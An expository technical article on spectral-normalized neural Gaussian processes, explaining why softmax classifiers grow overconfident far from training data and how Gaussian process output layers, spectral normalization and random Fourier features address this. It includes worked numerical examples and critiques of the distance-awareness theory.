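# Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes and Gaussian Process Output Layers

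## Why a softmax layer is confident far from its training data, and what a Gaussian process layer does instead

A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a neural network classifier that returns a variance along with its class probabilities. The variance should grow as an input becomes less like the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP, which replaces the last layer of an ordinary network with an approximate Gaussian process and caps the size of the weights in the earlier layers. SNGP still needs only one pass per input, whereas many other methods for estimating uncertainty run several networks, or one network several times.

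One of their examples is a chatbot for weather questions. Users can type anything into it, so for each message it has to decide whether to call one of its weather services or abstain. An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to that decision because of the geometry of its last layer.

### The linear head and the decision boundary

A classifier has two parts. The body is the network up to its last hidden layer, and it turns an input $x$ (an image, a sentence) into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the hidden features. The head is the output layer, which turns those features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

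$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The confidence of a prediction is the largest of these probabilities. With two classes, it depends only on the difference $z$ between the two logits and equals $\sigma(|z|)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

An ordinary head is linear. Ignoring a constant offset, it computes $z = w^\top h(x)$, where $w$ is a learned weight vector. The two classes tie at the decision boundary, where $z = 0$, and $|z|$ is the distance from $h(x)$ to that boundary multiplied by the length of $w$. The training data influenced $w$, but the formula has no term for where those data lie.

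Suppose a point has a logit of 2, so its confidence is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. A point ten times as far from the origin along the same ray in feature space has a logit of 20, and its confidence falls short of 100% by about two parts in a billion. The confidence increases even if there is no training example anywhere near the second point.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this also happens in the input space, for whole networks built from ReLU units (units that output $\max(0,t)$). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each. A ray from the origin therefore eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, every logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others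 grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, does not help, because the gap still grows without limit after the division.

The theorem does not fully cover images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image cannot be moved along a ray indefinitely. Measurements in the same paper provide some evidence for images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object. Its average confidence was 0.95 on test images of those objects and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The network is old, so these figures are better read as an illustration of the effect than as a measure of its size in current systems.

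A partial repair that adds little computation keeps the linear head but puts a Gaussian distribution over its weights instead of giving each a single value. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes this keeps the confidence below a limit that is less than 1. The logit now has a variance $v$, and their approximation divides the logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$ before computing the probability. With an illustrative variance of 1, the earlier logit of 2 gives a confidence of 84%. Ten times as far out, the logit is 20 and the variance is 100, since the variance grows with the square of the distance, and the confidence levels off at about 96%. That is better than 100%, but the confidence is still higher far from the data than close to it.

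The same three researchers traced the remaining problem to this quadratic growth. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), they added infinitely many ReLU features through a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, fast enough to make the prediction maximally uncertain as the distance goes to infinity. SNGP uses a different kind of Gaussian process, whose variance levels off while the predicted logit shrinks towards zero.

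### Gaussian processes and the RBF kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ fixes the covariances of that distribution, which is to say how closely the values at two inputs go together before any data have come in. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

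$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x' \rVert^2\right)$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel amplitude, a constant that multiplies the kernel, sets the scale of the GP's variance and is 1 here.

Given $N$ training inputs with numerical targets $y$ and observation noise of variance $\tau$, the GP's mean and variance at a new input have exact formulas:

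$$m(x) = k_*^\top (K + \tau I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k_*^\top (K + \tau I)^{-1} k_*$$

$K$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses the same expressions, with the variance multiplied by a constant, to explain how SNGP behaves.

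In the smallest case, with one training point and noise $\tau = 0.1$, the variance at distance $d$ from that point is $1 - e^{-d^2}/1.1$. If the target there was 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Distance from the training point | Kernel value | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The variance at distance 0 is 0.09 rather than 0 because the single observation was noisy. By distance 3, in any direction, the GP has nearly returned to its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the GP supplies the logits of a classifier, a mean near 0 for every class gives nearly equal probabilities, so the prediction becomes uncertain far from the data, where the linear head became certain.

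Hein and colleagues had already proved a related result for RBF networks, whose logits are weighted sums of radial basis functions centred on the training points. Far enough from all of those points, these networks assign each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. They wrote that obtaining a similar result for a class of neural networks was a very important open problem.

### Why an exact Gaussian process will not do

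One might simply train a GP on the images themselves. Three obstacles stand in the way.

The first is that the formulas require inverting an $N \times N$ matrix, and the work grows with the cube of $N$, so twice as many examples take eight times as long. For 50,000 training images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

Classification adds a second difficulty. The exact formulas hold only when the targets have Gaussian noise, which class labels do not. Once a sigmoid or softmax links the function to the labels, the posterior (the distribution over functions after seeing the data) has no closed form. Statisticians handle both problems with approximations such as variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution by optimization, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior. Liu and colleagues did not use these methods because they complicate the training of a large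 network, and looked for one that would fit into the usual training procedure.

The third obstacle, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that an RBF kernel on raw images compares them pixel by pixel. Shifting a photograph of a cat slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the content. The kernel cannot adapt to this kind of structure, so GPs tend to generalize badly on high-dimensional data.

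The usual solution is to place the GP on top of the features extracted by a network's body, so that distances are measured between hidden features. This can fail through feature collapse, where the body maps a novel input to the same hidden features as a familiar one. Training does not penalise this, so a body that has learned to separate lorries from birds can discard everything that does not help with that task, including whatever would distinguish a lorry from a kind of vehicle it has never processed. If the two end up at the same point in feature space, the kernel value between them is 1 and the variance is 0.09, as in the first row of the table. No head can recover the discarded difference, so SNGP constrains the body as well as replacing the head.

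### Lack of data, noisy labels, and what the estimate is for

A classifier can be uncertain because it has seen too little relevant data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the labels are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty), as when a picture is so blurred that people disagree about what it shows. More data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

In the one-point example, $n$ training observations at the same place reduce the variance there to $1 - n/(n + 0.1)$, which is 0.09 for one observation and 0.01 for ten. The formula does not include the targets $y$, so ten contradictory observations reduce the variance as much as ten that agree. Their disagreement affects only the mean. The analogous case in a classifier is an input that is close to plenty of training data but has class probabilities near 50–50.

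The distinction between noise and ignorance is less firm than the terms suggest. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat it as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as noise under one choice of model and input features and as ignorance under another. For example, noise in a low-resolution image may well disappear with a better camera.

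Liu and colleagues recommend using distance from the decision boundary to find ambiguous cases when test inputs come from the same source as the training data. They prefer distance from the training data when the input distribution may shift and errors could have serious consequences, and they support this preference with a formal worst-case argument.

In practice, the system abstains or hands the case to a person when the uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold. Hein and colleagues suggest that in medical diagnosis, a doctor would check the result. Liu and colleagues report that when identifying bacteria from DNA, about 60 to 80% of the sequences in real data can come from classes that nobody has studied. A classifier that cannot abstain would assign them all to known classes.

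### Measures and test data

Experiments on SNGP often report five measures. Accuracy, calibration error and likelihood evaluate the class probabilities. AUROC and AUPR measure how well an uncertainty score separates novel inputs from familiar ones.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that are right | 90 right out of 100 gives 90% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of predictions with similar confidence | 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, give 0.10 |
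| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | Average of $-\ln p$, with $p$ the probability given to the true class | $p = 0.9$ costs 0.11 and $p = 0.01$ costs 4.6 |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random novel input has a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one | 0.90 means the right order in 9 of 10 such pairs; guessing gives 0.50 |
| AUPR (area under the precision–recall curve) | Precision (share of flagged inputs that are novel) averaged over all levels of recall (share of novel inputs flagged) | If 10% of inputs are novel, guessing gives about 0.10 |

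A model can have a perfect ECE even if it ignores its input. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives each class 10% has an accuracy and a confidence of 10%, so its ECE is 0. Its NLL is a poor 2.3, so researchers usually report both metrics.

Most of the image experiments use small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has a hundred finer classes in the same format, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of houses. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN is far out-of-domain data because its images look nothing like the training images. CIFAR-100 is near out-of-domain data, which is harder to detect. Corrupted test sets such as CIFAR-10-C keep the original classes but degrade the images with noise, blur and other corruptions of increasing severity, to test whether confidence falls along with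 accuracy.

CLINC is a language dataset of requests to a digital assistant. Liu and colleagues report that it covers 150 services with 150 training sentences each, plus 1,500 requests that fall outside all of them.

The standard of comparison is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg call it the de facto gold standard, but the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of networks. Averaging alone does not fix overconfidence far from the training data, because if all the networks are confident about the same class, their average is confident too.

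### SNGP from input to probability

Training differs little from the ordinary kind. Gradient descent adjusts the body and the head together, and spectral normalization scales down any weight matrix in the body whose largest singular value (the most it can stretch a vector) exceeds a bound $c$. In the last pass over the data the procedure also accumulates a matrix $\Sigma$, which records how uncertain the head's weights remain. A new input then goes through these steps:

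1. The body computes the hidden features $h(x)$.
2. A layer with fixed random weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns them into $D$ cosine features, $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2\sigma^2/D}\,\cos(W h(x) + b)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the kernel amplitude. Inner products of these features approximate the RBF kernel.
3. Learned weights $\beta_k$ give the mean logit of each class, $\phi(x)^\top \beta_k$.
4. The matrix from training gives the variance, $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$.
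5. The model divides the logits by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda v}$, where $v$ is the variance and $\lambda$ is usually $\pi/8$, and applies softmax.

With $D = 1{,}024$, the value in the paper's experiments, computing the variance takes on the order of a million multiplications per input, regardless of the number of training examples. No step scales with $N^3$ any longer. In exchange, the GP is now an approximation, and the network body preserves distances only approximately.

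Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, presented the method at NeurIPS in 2020. Their longer 2022 paper added the kernel amplitude, extended the experiments to the large ImageNet dataset and to bacterial DNA, and combined SNGP with ensembles and with data augmentation. It also changed the default last step from averaging the softmax over ten random draws of the logits, as in the 2020 experiments, to the division in step 5. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the longer paper as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2023).

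Other groups have since combined spectrally regularized feature extractors with different probabilistic output layers. Gillis and Trappenberg count SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but with a reservation that also applies to related methods. A single network has only one set of hidden features, so its variance cannot reflect the disagreement between networks trained from different starting points.

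## The worst-case argument for uncertainty that grows with distance

Liu and colleagues motivate SNGP with a result from decision theory. When the training data give no information about an input, the prediction that performs best under the least favourable labels is a uniform distribution over the classes. Their proof is short and convincing, but their argument connecting this result to distance is looser, and their formal definition of distance awareness can fail on a dataset of only two points.

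### Proper scoring rules

To compare predictions, one needs a loss. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a predicted distribution $p$ and the label $y$ that turns out to be true. It is proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution of the labels, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. The log score, $-\ln p_y$, is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score:

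$$B(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[y = k]\right)^2$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct 70% of the time. Predicting 70% for it gives an expected Brier score of 0.42, while predicting 50% or 90% gives 0.50.

ECE does not have this property. The ten-class example in the previous section showed that a model that ignores its input can have an ECE of 0, so a low ECE does not identify the true distribution. With such a loss, the worst-case problem can have infinitely many solutions. Liu and colleagues point out that the log and Brier scores, which are proper, are both upper bounds on the calibration error, so minimizing either also limits miscalibration.

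### The minimax problem and its solution

Liu and colleagues divide the possible inputs into a training domain $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ and everything outside it. For the weather chatbot, the domain is the set of weather questions. Even an infinite supply of weather questions would reveal nothing about the correct response to other messages, so nobody can minimize the expected score over all inputs directly. The authors minimize the worst case instead:

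$$\inf_{p}\ \sup_{p^*}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[s(p, p^* \mid x)\right]$$

Here $s(p, p^* \mid x)$ is the expected score at input $x$ if the labels follow the distribution $p^*$. The supremum is over every $p^*$ that agrees with the training data inside the domain, and $p^*$ can be anything outside it. Game theorists call this a game against nature, an opponent that responds to each prediction with the worst permitted $p^*$.

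The solution combines the trained prediction with a uniform one:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\, P(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) + \frac{1}{K}\, P(x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})$$

The table uses an example with ten classes to show why a uniform prediction is the safest choice outside the domain. "Right" means that the favoured class is the true one. The other nine classes share the remaining probability equally.

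| Prediction | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Log score if right | Log score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every class | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 50% for one class | 0.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 2.89 |
| 99% for one class | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 6.80 |

The uniform prediction has a Brier score of 0.90 whatever the label. Any other prediction can score better or worse depending on the label, but only the worst case counts in this problem.

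### The proof

The proof has four steps:

1. The domain and its complement do not overlap, so the total risk is the sum of an inside part and an outside part, each weighted by the share of inputs that fall there.
2. Inside the domain, the theorem takes the trained prediction as given.
3. Outside it, nothing links the labels at one input to those at another. The worst case can therefore occur at every input at once, and a prediction that minimizes the worst score at each input also minimizes the worst total.
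4. At any single input outside the domain, the uniform distribution is the only prediction that minimizes the worst score.

For the Brier score, the last step follows from the formula $\sum_k p_k^2 - 2p_j + 1$, where $j$ is the true class. The score is highest when the true class has the smallest predicted probability, which is at most $1/K$. The sum of squares is at least $1/K$, so the worst score is at least $1/K - 2/K + 1 = 1 - 1/K$. Only the uniform distribution attains this bound, which is 0.90 for ten classes.

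Liu and colleagues prove the step for a wider family, the Bregman scores, which includes both the log and the Brier score. They use a theorem from *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004), which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution with the highest entropy among those still possible is also the prediction with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Entropy here is a measure of spread that depends on the chosen score. For a Bregman score it is $-\sum_k \psi(p_k)$, where $\psi(p)$ is $p \ln p$ for the log score and $p^2$, up to a constant, for the Brier score. When the probabilities must sum to 1, this entropy is highest where $\psi'(p_k)$ is the same for every class, and since $\psi'$ is strictly monotonic, all the $p_k$ are then equal.

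The 2020 paper calls $\psi$ strictly concave at this point, but $\psi$ has to be strictly convex for the uniform distribution to maximize the entropy. It is strictly convex in both examples, so this looks like a slip that does not affect the result.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the probability that an input is in the domain is known. Liu and colleagues write that their aim is "not to construct a practical algorithm" but to show that the best prediction depends on this probability, so any good method would have to account for it in some way.

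The proof also assumes that each input is definitely inside or definitely outside the domain, so the weights in the solution are 1 and 0. With intermediate weights, the mixture is a sensible compromise but not generally the minimax solution. A two-class example, worked out here rather than taken from the papers, shows this. Suppose an input has a 50% chance of being in the domain, where its label would certainly be A. The mixture gives A a probability of 75%. If every label outside the domain is B, then A and B are equally likely overall, and the mixture has an expected Brier score of 0.625. A 50–50 prediction has a lower (better) score of 0.50, whatever the labels outside the domain are. The theorem of Grünwald and Dawid gives the same answer, because 50–50 is the most spread-out distribution that the assumptions allow. Confidence should still fall as an input becomes less likely to belong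 to the domain, but in this example it should fall faster than the mixture implies.

The larger gap is that the theorem does not prove that estimating the domain probability requires distance awareness. Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition for optimal uncertainty because, they argue, a model can estimate the domain probability only if it has a good notion of how far an input is from the training data. That is plausible, but one could also estimate the probability with a separate model of the input density, or train a classifier on examples from outside the domain. Liu and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that other researchers had used the same solution as a training objective, together with adversarial training or generative models. The theorem supports those methods as much as it supports a Gaussian process, so it is better read as a motivation for SNGP than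 as a derivation of it.

### The definition of distance awareness

In the 2022 paper, a predictive distribution is distance aware if some summary of its uncertainty $u(x)$, such as its variance or entropy, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}}\left[d_X(x, x')\right]$$

The function $v$ is monotonic, and $d_X$ is a metric suited to the data. For sentences, $d_X$ should reflect differences in meaning rather than the number of changed words. The definition includes no method for finding such a metric. The 2020 version is almost the same but averages the squared distance.

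Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for a network. The head must be distance aware, so that its uncertainty reflects distances between hidden features. This rules out a linear head. The body must preserve distances, so that those hidden distances correspond to meaningful distances between inputs. This amounts to a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits how far the body may stretch or shrink any distance and therefore rules out feature collapse.

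### A counterexample with two training points

A GP with an RBF kernel does not satisfy the definition, at least as written, though both papers offer it as a classic model that does. The following check, again original to this discussion, uses the same kernel and noise as the earlier one-point example, but with two training points on a line, at −10 and +10.

| Test point | Average distance | Average squared distance | Distance to the nearest training point | GP variance |
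|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.00 |
| +10 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 0.09 |
| +11 | 11 | 221 | 1 | 0.67 |
| +13 | 13 | 269 | 3 | 0.9999 |

The points 0 and +10 have the same average distance to the data, so the 2022 definition requires them to have the same uncertainty. But +10 is a training point and 0 is in the middle of a large gap, so the GP's variance is correctly eleven times as large at 0. The same conflict would arise if each training point were replaced with a tight cluster of equal size.

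The squared version is even worse, because the average squared distance to a dataset equals the squared distance to its mean plus a constant. A model that followed this definition would therefore be most certain at the mean of the data, which in this example is 0, where there are no data. This problem is not rare, because classes usually form separate clusters.

The distance to the nearest training point avoids the problem, as the fourth column shows. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) uses this distance in its definition and also gives a simple worst-case bound based on it. Suppose that the true function and the learned one each change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at the training points. At a distance $d$ from the nearest training point, each can have changed by at most $Ld$,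 so they differ by at most $2Ld + \varepsilon$. This bound supplies the missing link between worst-case risk and distance, but only for numerical predictions and only if $L$ is known.

Even when distance is measured to the nearest observation, an RBF GP fits the definition only approximately, because its variance also depends on how many observations are nearby. For example, the variance is 0.02 at a distance of 0.1 from a location with ten observations, but 0.09 at a location with a single observation, where the distance is 0.

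A weaker, local test checks only whether uncertainty rises as one moves directly away from the nearest training point. In *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) apply this test at randomly sampled points. An earlier method of theirs, which handles each input coordinate separately, passed at about 85% of the points. With training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), that method's error bound can also drop to zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), because each coordinate value appears in one of the training points. Their corrected method passed at 98 to 99% of the points, which matched a GP. A GP therefore nearly passes the local test, even though it fails Liu and colleagues' published definition.

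*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) uses an even looser standard, that variance should be smallest near the training data and increase with distance from it. It reports that SNGP meets this standard in its comparison. This is probably what people usually mean when they call a model distance aware.

### When the worst case is too cautious

The uniform prediction is optimal only against an adversary. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to adopt the minimax principle, and they warn that all minimax approaches have problems. Liu and colleagues concede that their solution is conservative, because it assumes that the classes are entirely distinct in meaning and that the true label outside the domain is always as far as possible from the prediction. This pessimism seems reasonable in their example of a cancer prognosis model, where the true label is a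 different type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment.

It seems less so for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for trucks, when the input is a pickup truck from CIFAR-100. "Truck" is a fairly good answer, and Liu and colleagues accept that a non-uniform prediction makes sense here. Going by the ten-class table, a 99% confident guess gets a better Brier score on average than a uniform one if it is right more than about 55% of the time. Guesses on near out-of-domain inputs may well be right that often if a related class counts as correct.

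Distance from the decision boundary works better than distance from the data for finding ambiguous inputs inside the training domain. Liu and colleagues consider the two distances equally important, and SNGP's final probabilities combine them, since the logit reflects distance from the boundary and the variance reflects distance from the data.

However, combining the logit and its variance into a single confidence loses information. With two classes, a logit of 0.50 with a variance of 0.01 gives a confidence of 62%, and so does a logit of 0.59 with a variance of 1. The first input is ambiguous but familiar, while the second is unlike anything in the training data. A reviewer would probably want to know which is which, and would need the variance to tell.

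The 2020 paper contains some visual evidence of this difference. Liu and colleagues trained models on two-dimensional datasets with two classes of 500 points each, then mapped uncertainty using both the predicted probability and the variance of the logit. The probability maps followed the decision boundary more closely. They suggested that the variance might be the better measure for calibration and for detecting out-of-domain inputs, but left the comparison to future work.

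## Random Fourier features: turning the Gaussian process into a linear layer

SNGP avoids the $N \times N$ kernel matrix of an exact GP by mapping each input to features whose inner products approximate the kernel. Rahimi and Recht introduced this technique in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007). It turns the GP head into a linear layer on top of fixed random cosines, and gradient descent can train that layer like any other. The approximation introduces an error in every kernel value, and a model with far more training examples than features can lose most of the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

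### From the kernel to random cosines

Bochner's theorem, a result from harmonic analysis, covers kernels that depend only on the difference $\delta = h - h'$ between two points. If such a kernel is continuous and equals 1 at $\delta = 0$, it is the average of $\cos(w^\top \delta)$ over some probability distribution of the vector $w$. For the RBF kernel, that distribution is Gaussian:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim N(0,\, I/\ell^2)}\left[\cos(w^\top \delta)\right]$$

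The length-scale $\ell$, which was 1 in the earlier examples, sets how quickly the kernel falls with distance. Other kernels of this type correspond to other distributions of $w$.

One can estimate the average by drawing $D$ random vectors and averaging their cosines. For a network layer, though, each term has to split into one factor that depends only on $h$ and another that depends only on $h'$. A random phase $b$, drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, makes this possible:

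$$2\cos(w^\top h + b)\cos(w^\top h' + b) = \cos(w^\top \delta) + \cos\left(w^\top (h + h') + 2b\right)$$

The last term averages to zero over $b$, so the product on the left has the right average. This gives the features that SNGP uses, here with the length-scale and the amplitude $\sigma^2$ written out:

$$\phi_j(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos\left(\frac{w_j^\top h}{\ell} + b_j\right), \qquad w_j \sim N(0, I), \quad b_j \sim U(0, 2\pi)$$

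The inner product $\phi(h)^\top \phi(h')$ equals $\sigma^2$ times the RBF kernel on average, and its error shrinks as $D$ grows.

### Bayesian linear regression on 1,024 features

Since the vectors $w_j$ and phases $b_j$ are fixed, the only trainable part of the head is the weight vector $\beta_k$ of each class. If each weight has an independent standard Gaussian prior, the logits $\phi(h)^\top \beta_k$ and $\phi(h')^\top \beta_k$ at two inputs have covariance $\phi(h)^\top \phi(h')$, so they follow a GP with the approximate kernel. This replaces a distribution over functions with a distribution over $D$ weights per class, which is Bayesian linear regression.

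Let $\Phi$ be the $N \times D$ matrix of training features. With numerical targets $y$ and noise variance $\tau$, the standard regression formulas are:

$$m(x) = \phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi + \tau I)^{-1} \Phi^\top y, \qquad v(x) = \tau\, \phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi + \tau I)^{-1} \phi$$

These look different from the GP formulas given earlier, which used the kernel matrix $K$ and the vector $k_*$. With the approximate kernel, $K = \Phi\Phi^\top$ and $k_* = \Phi\phi$, and the two versions are identical. To see this, note that $\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top + \tau I)$ and $(\Phi^\top\Phi + \tau I)\Phi^\top$ are the same matrix. Multiplying by both inverses gives

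$$(\Phi^\top\Phi + \tau I)^{-1}\Phi^\top = \Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top + \tau I)^{-1},$$

which shows that the means agree. Multiplying this by $\Phi$ on the right and subtracting the result from $I$ gives a case of the Woodbury identity:

$$\tau(\Phi^\top\Phi + \tau I)^{-1} = I - \Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top + \tau I)^{-1}\Phi$$

Multiplying this by $\phi^\top$ on the left and $\phi$ on the right gives $v(x) = k(x,x) - k_*^\top(K + \tau I)^{-1}k_*$, the GP variance. Switching from kernels to weights is therefore exact, and all of the error comes from approximating the kernel.

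Liu and colleagues make the same argument in the 2022 paper but leave out the factor $\tau$, so their variance is $1/\tau$ times the one here. They also define $\tau$ as the variance of the weight prior and then use it as the inverse of that variance, which looks like a slip but makes no difference when $\tau = 1$.

The weight form needs only a $D \times D$ matrix, which has about a million entries for 1,024 features. For classification, SNGP uses a Laplace approximation to get a different covariance matrix of the same size.

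In the weight form of the earlier one-point example, the single observation with $\tau = 0.1$ reduces the variance of the weights from 1 to 0.09 along the direction of the training point's features and leaves it at 1 in the other 1,023 directions. If a test input has kernel value $k$ with the training point, a fraction $k^2$ of its feature vector's squared length lies along the training point's direction, so its variance is $0.09k^2 + (1 - k^2)$. At distance 1 this is 0.67, as in the earlier table.

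### The error in a kernel value

The two cosines in the product formula are uncorrelated, and their variances can be worked out exactly. For an amplitude of 1, the standard error of a kernel value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - k^2 + k^4/2}{D}}$$

where $k$ is the exact value. For 1,024 features, this gives:

| Distance in length-scales | Exact kernel value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.022 |
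| 1 | 0.61 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.031 |

The error is small for nearby points, but beyond about 2.6 length-scales it is larger than the kernel value itself. Two points that should have a similarity of practically 0 will typically have one of about 0.03 or −0.03. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many features.

Even the similarity of a point to itself is slightly wrong, because the squared length of the feature vector varies from point to point. *Federated Bayesian Optimization via Thompson Sampling* (2020) removes this part of the error by rescaling each feature vector to the correct length, a step that SNGP's formula doesn't include.

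The errors do not jump about at random as an input moves. They are sums of cosines, so they form smooth ripples about as wide as the kernel. Liu and colleagues observed this in a regression problem with one input, where the training points form two groups. They compared three models, all with an RBF kernel, on inputs between −12 and 12:

- The exact GP had a mean near zero and a high variance wherever there were no data.
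- The random-feature GP behaved in much the same way, except for periodic fluctuations in the gaps.
- A variational GP, which summarises the data with a small set of learned locations, did not return to a mean of zero in the gaps.

They wanted to check whether the variance still rises away from the data, and in this example it does. They do not claim that random features are the better approximation in general.

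### Variance starvation

When there are more training examples than features, the approximation can have a more serious flaw than the ripples, which *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2017) calls variance starvation. Bayesian optimization searches for the maximum of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, using a GP's variance to find regions worth exploring. In the paper's example, 1,000 Fourier features approximate a GP with one input. The confidence bounds are reasonable after 100 observations, but after 1,000 the variance is far too small relative to the mean. According to the paper, the problem becomes serious once the number of observations approaches or exceeds the number of features.

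This happens because the approximation has only $D$ directions in weight space. An exact GP with an RBF kernel has infinitely many, so a finite dataset always leaves some uncertain. In the approximation, each observation in a new place determines roughly one more direction, and once all $D$ are well determined, the variance is small everywhere, even far from any data.

The table below shows the size of the effect for 1,024 features and a noise variance of 0.1. The calculation assumes that the training points are all far apart, so each adds new information, and uses the Marchenko–Pastur law for the eigenvalues of large random matrices. The figures were calculated for this example and do not come from the papers.

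| Training points | Variance at a training point | Variance far from all data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| Any number, exact GP | 0.09 | 1.00 | 11 |

With 10,000 points, the variance is only about 10% higher far from the data than at a training point. Increasing the kernel amplitude would not fix this, because it would raise both variances.

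The variance far from the training data depends less on the number of examples than on the number of separate directions they occupy. SNGP can therefore keep that variance high even though the CIFAR training sets have 50,000 images, or 49 per feature, which is far too many by the rule of thumb from Bayesian optimization. If the body mapped each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to a single point, the training data would reduce the variance in at most ten of the 1,024 directions, and the average variance far away would still be at least 0.99. Trained classifiers tend to gather each class into a cluster. SNGP's Laplace covariance also gives little weight to examples that the model classifies confidently, which further slows the shrinkage of the variance.

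Tight clusters protect the variance, but they are also a symptom of feature collapse, which spectral normalization is meant to prevent. A body that preserves the differences between training images spreads them over more directions, which probably brings the head closer to variance starvation. One could measure how close a trained SNGP comes by counting the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ that are large compared with $\tau$.

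Evidence of practical harm comes mostly from outside classification, and some of it is tentative. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) tested two kinds of Fourier features on balancing an inverted pendulum. When actions carried no penalty, a strategy that seeks out uncertain outcomes did worse than one that ignores uncertainty with 1,296 random features, but not with 625 quadrature features. Quadrature features replace the random draw with a fixed numerical integration rule. The paper suggests that variance starvation might be the reason for the difference. Quadrature would be hard to use in SNGP, because the number of points in a full grid grows exponentially with the number of hidden features.

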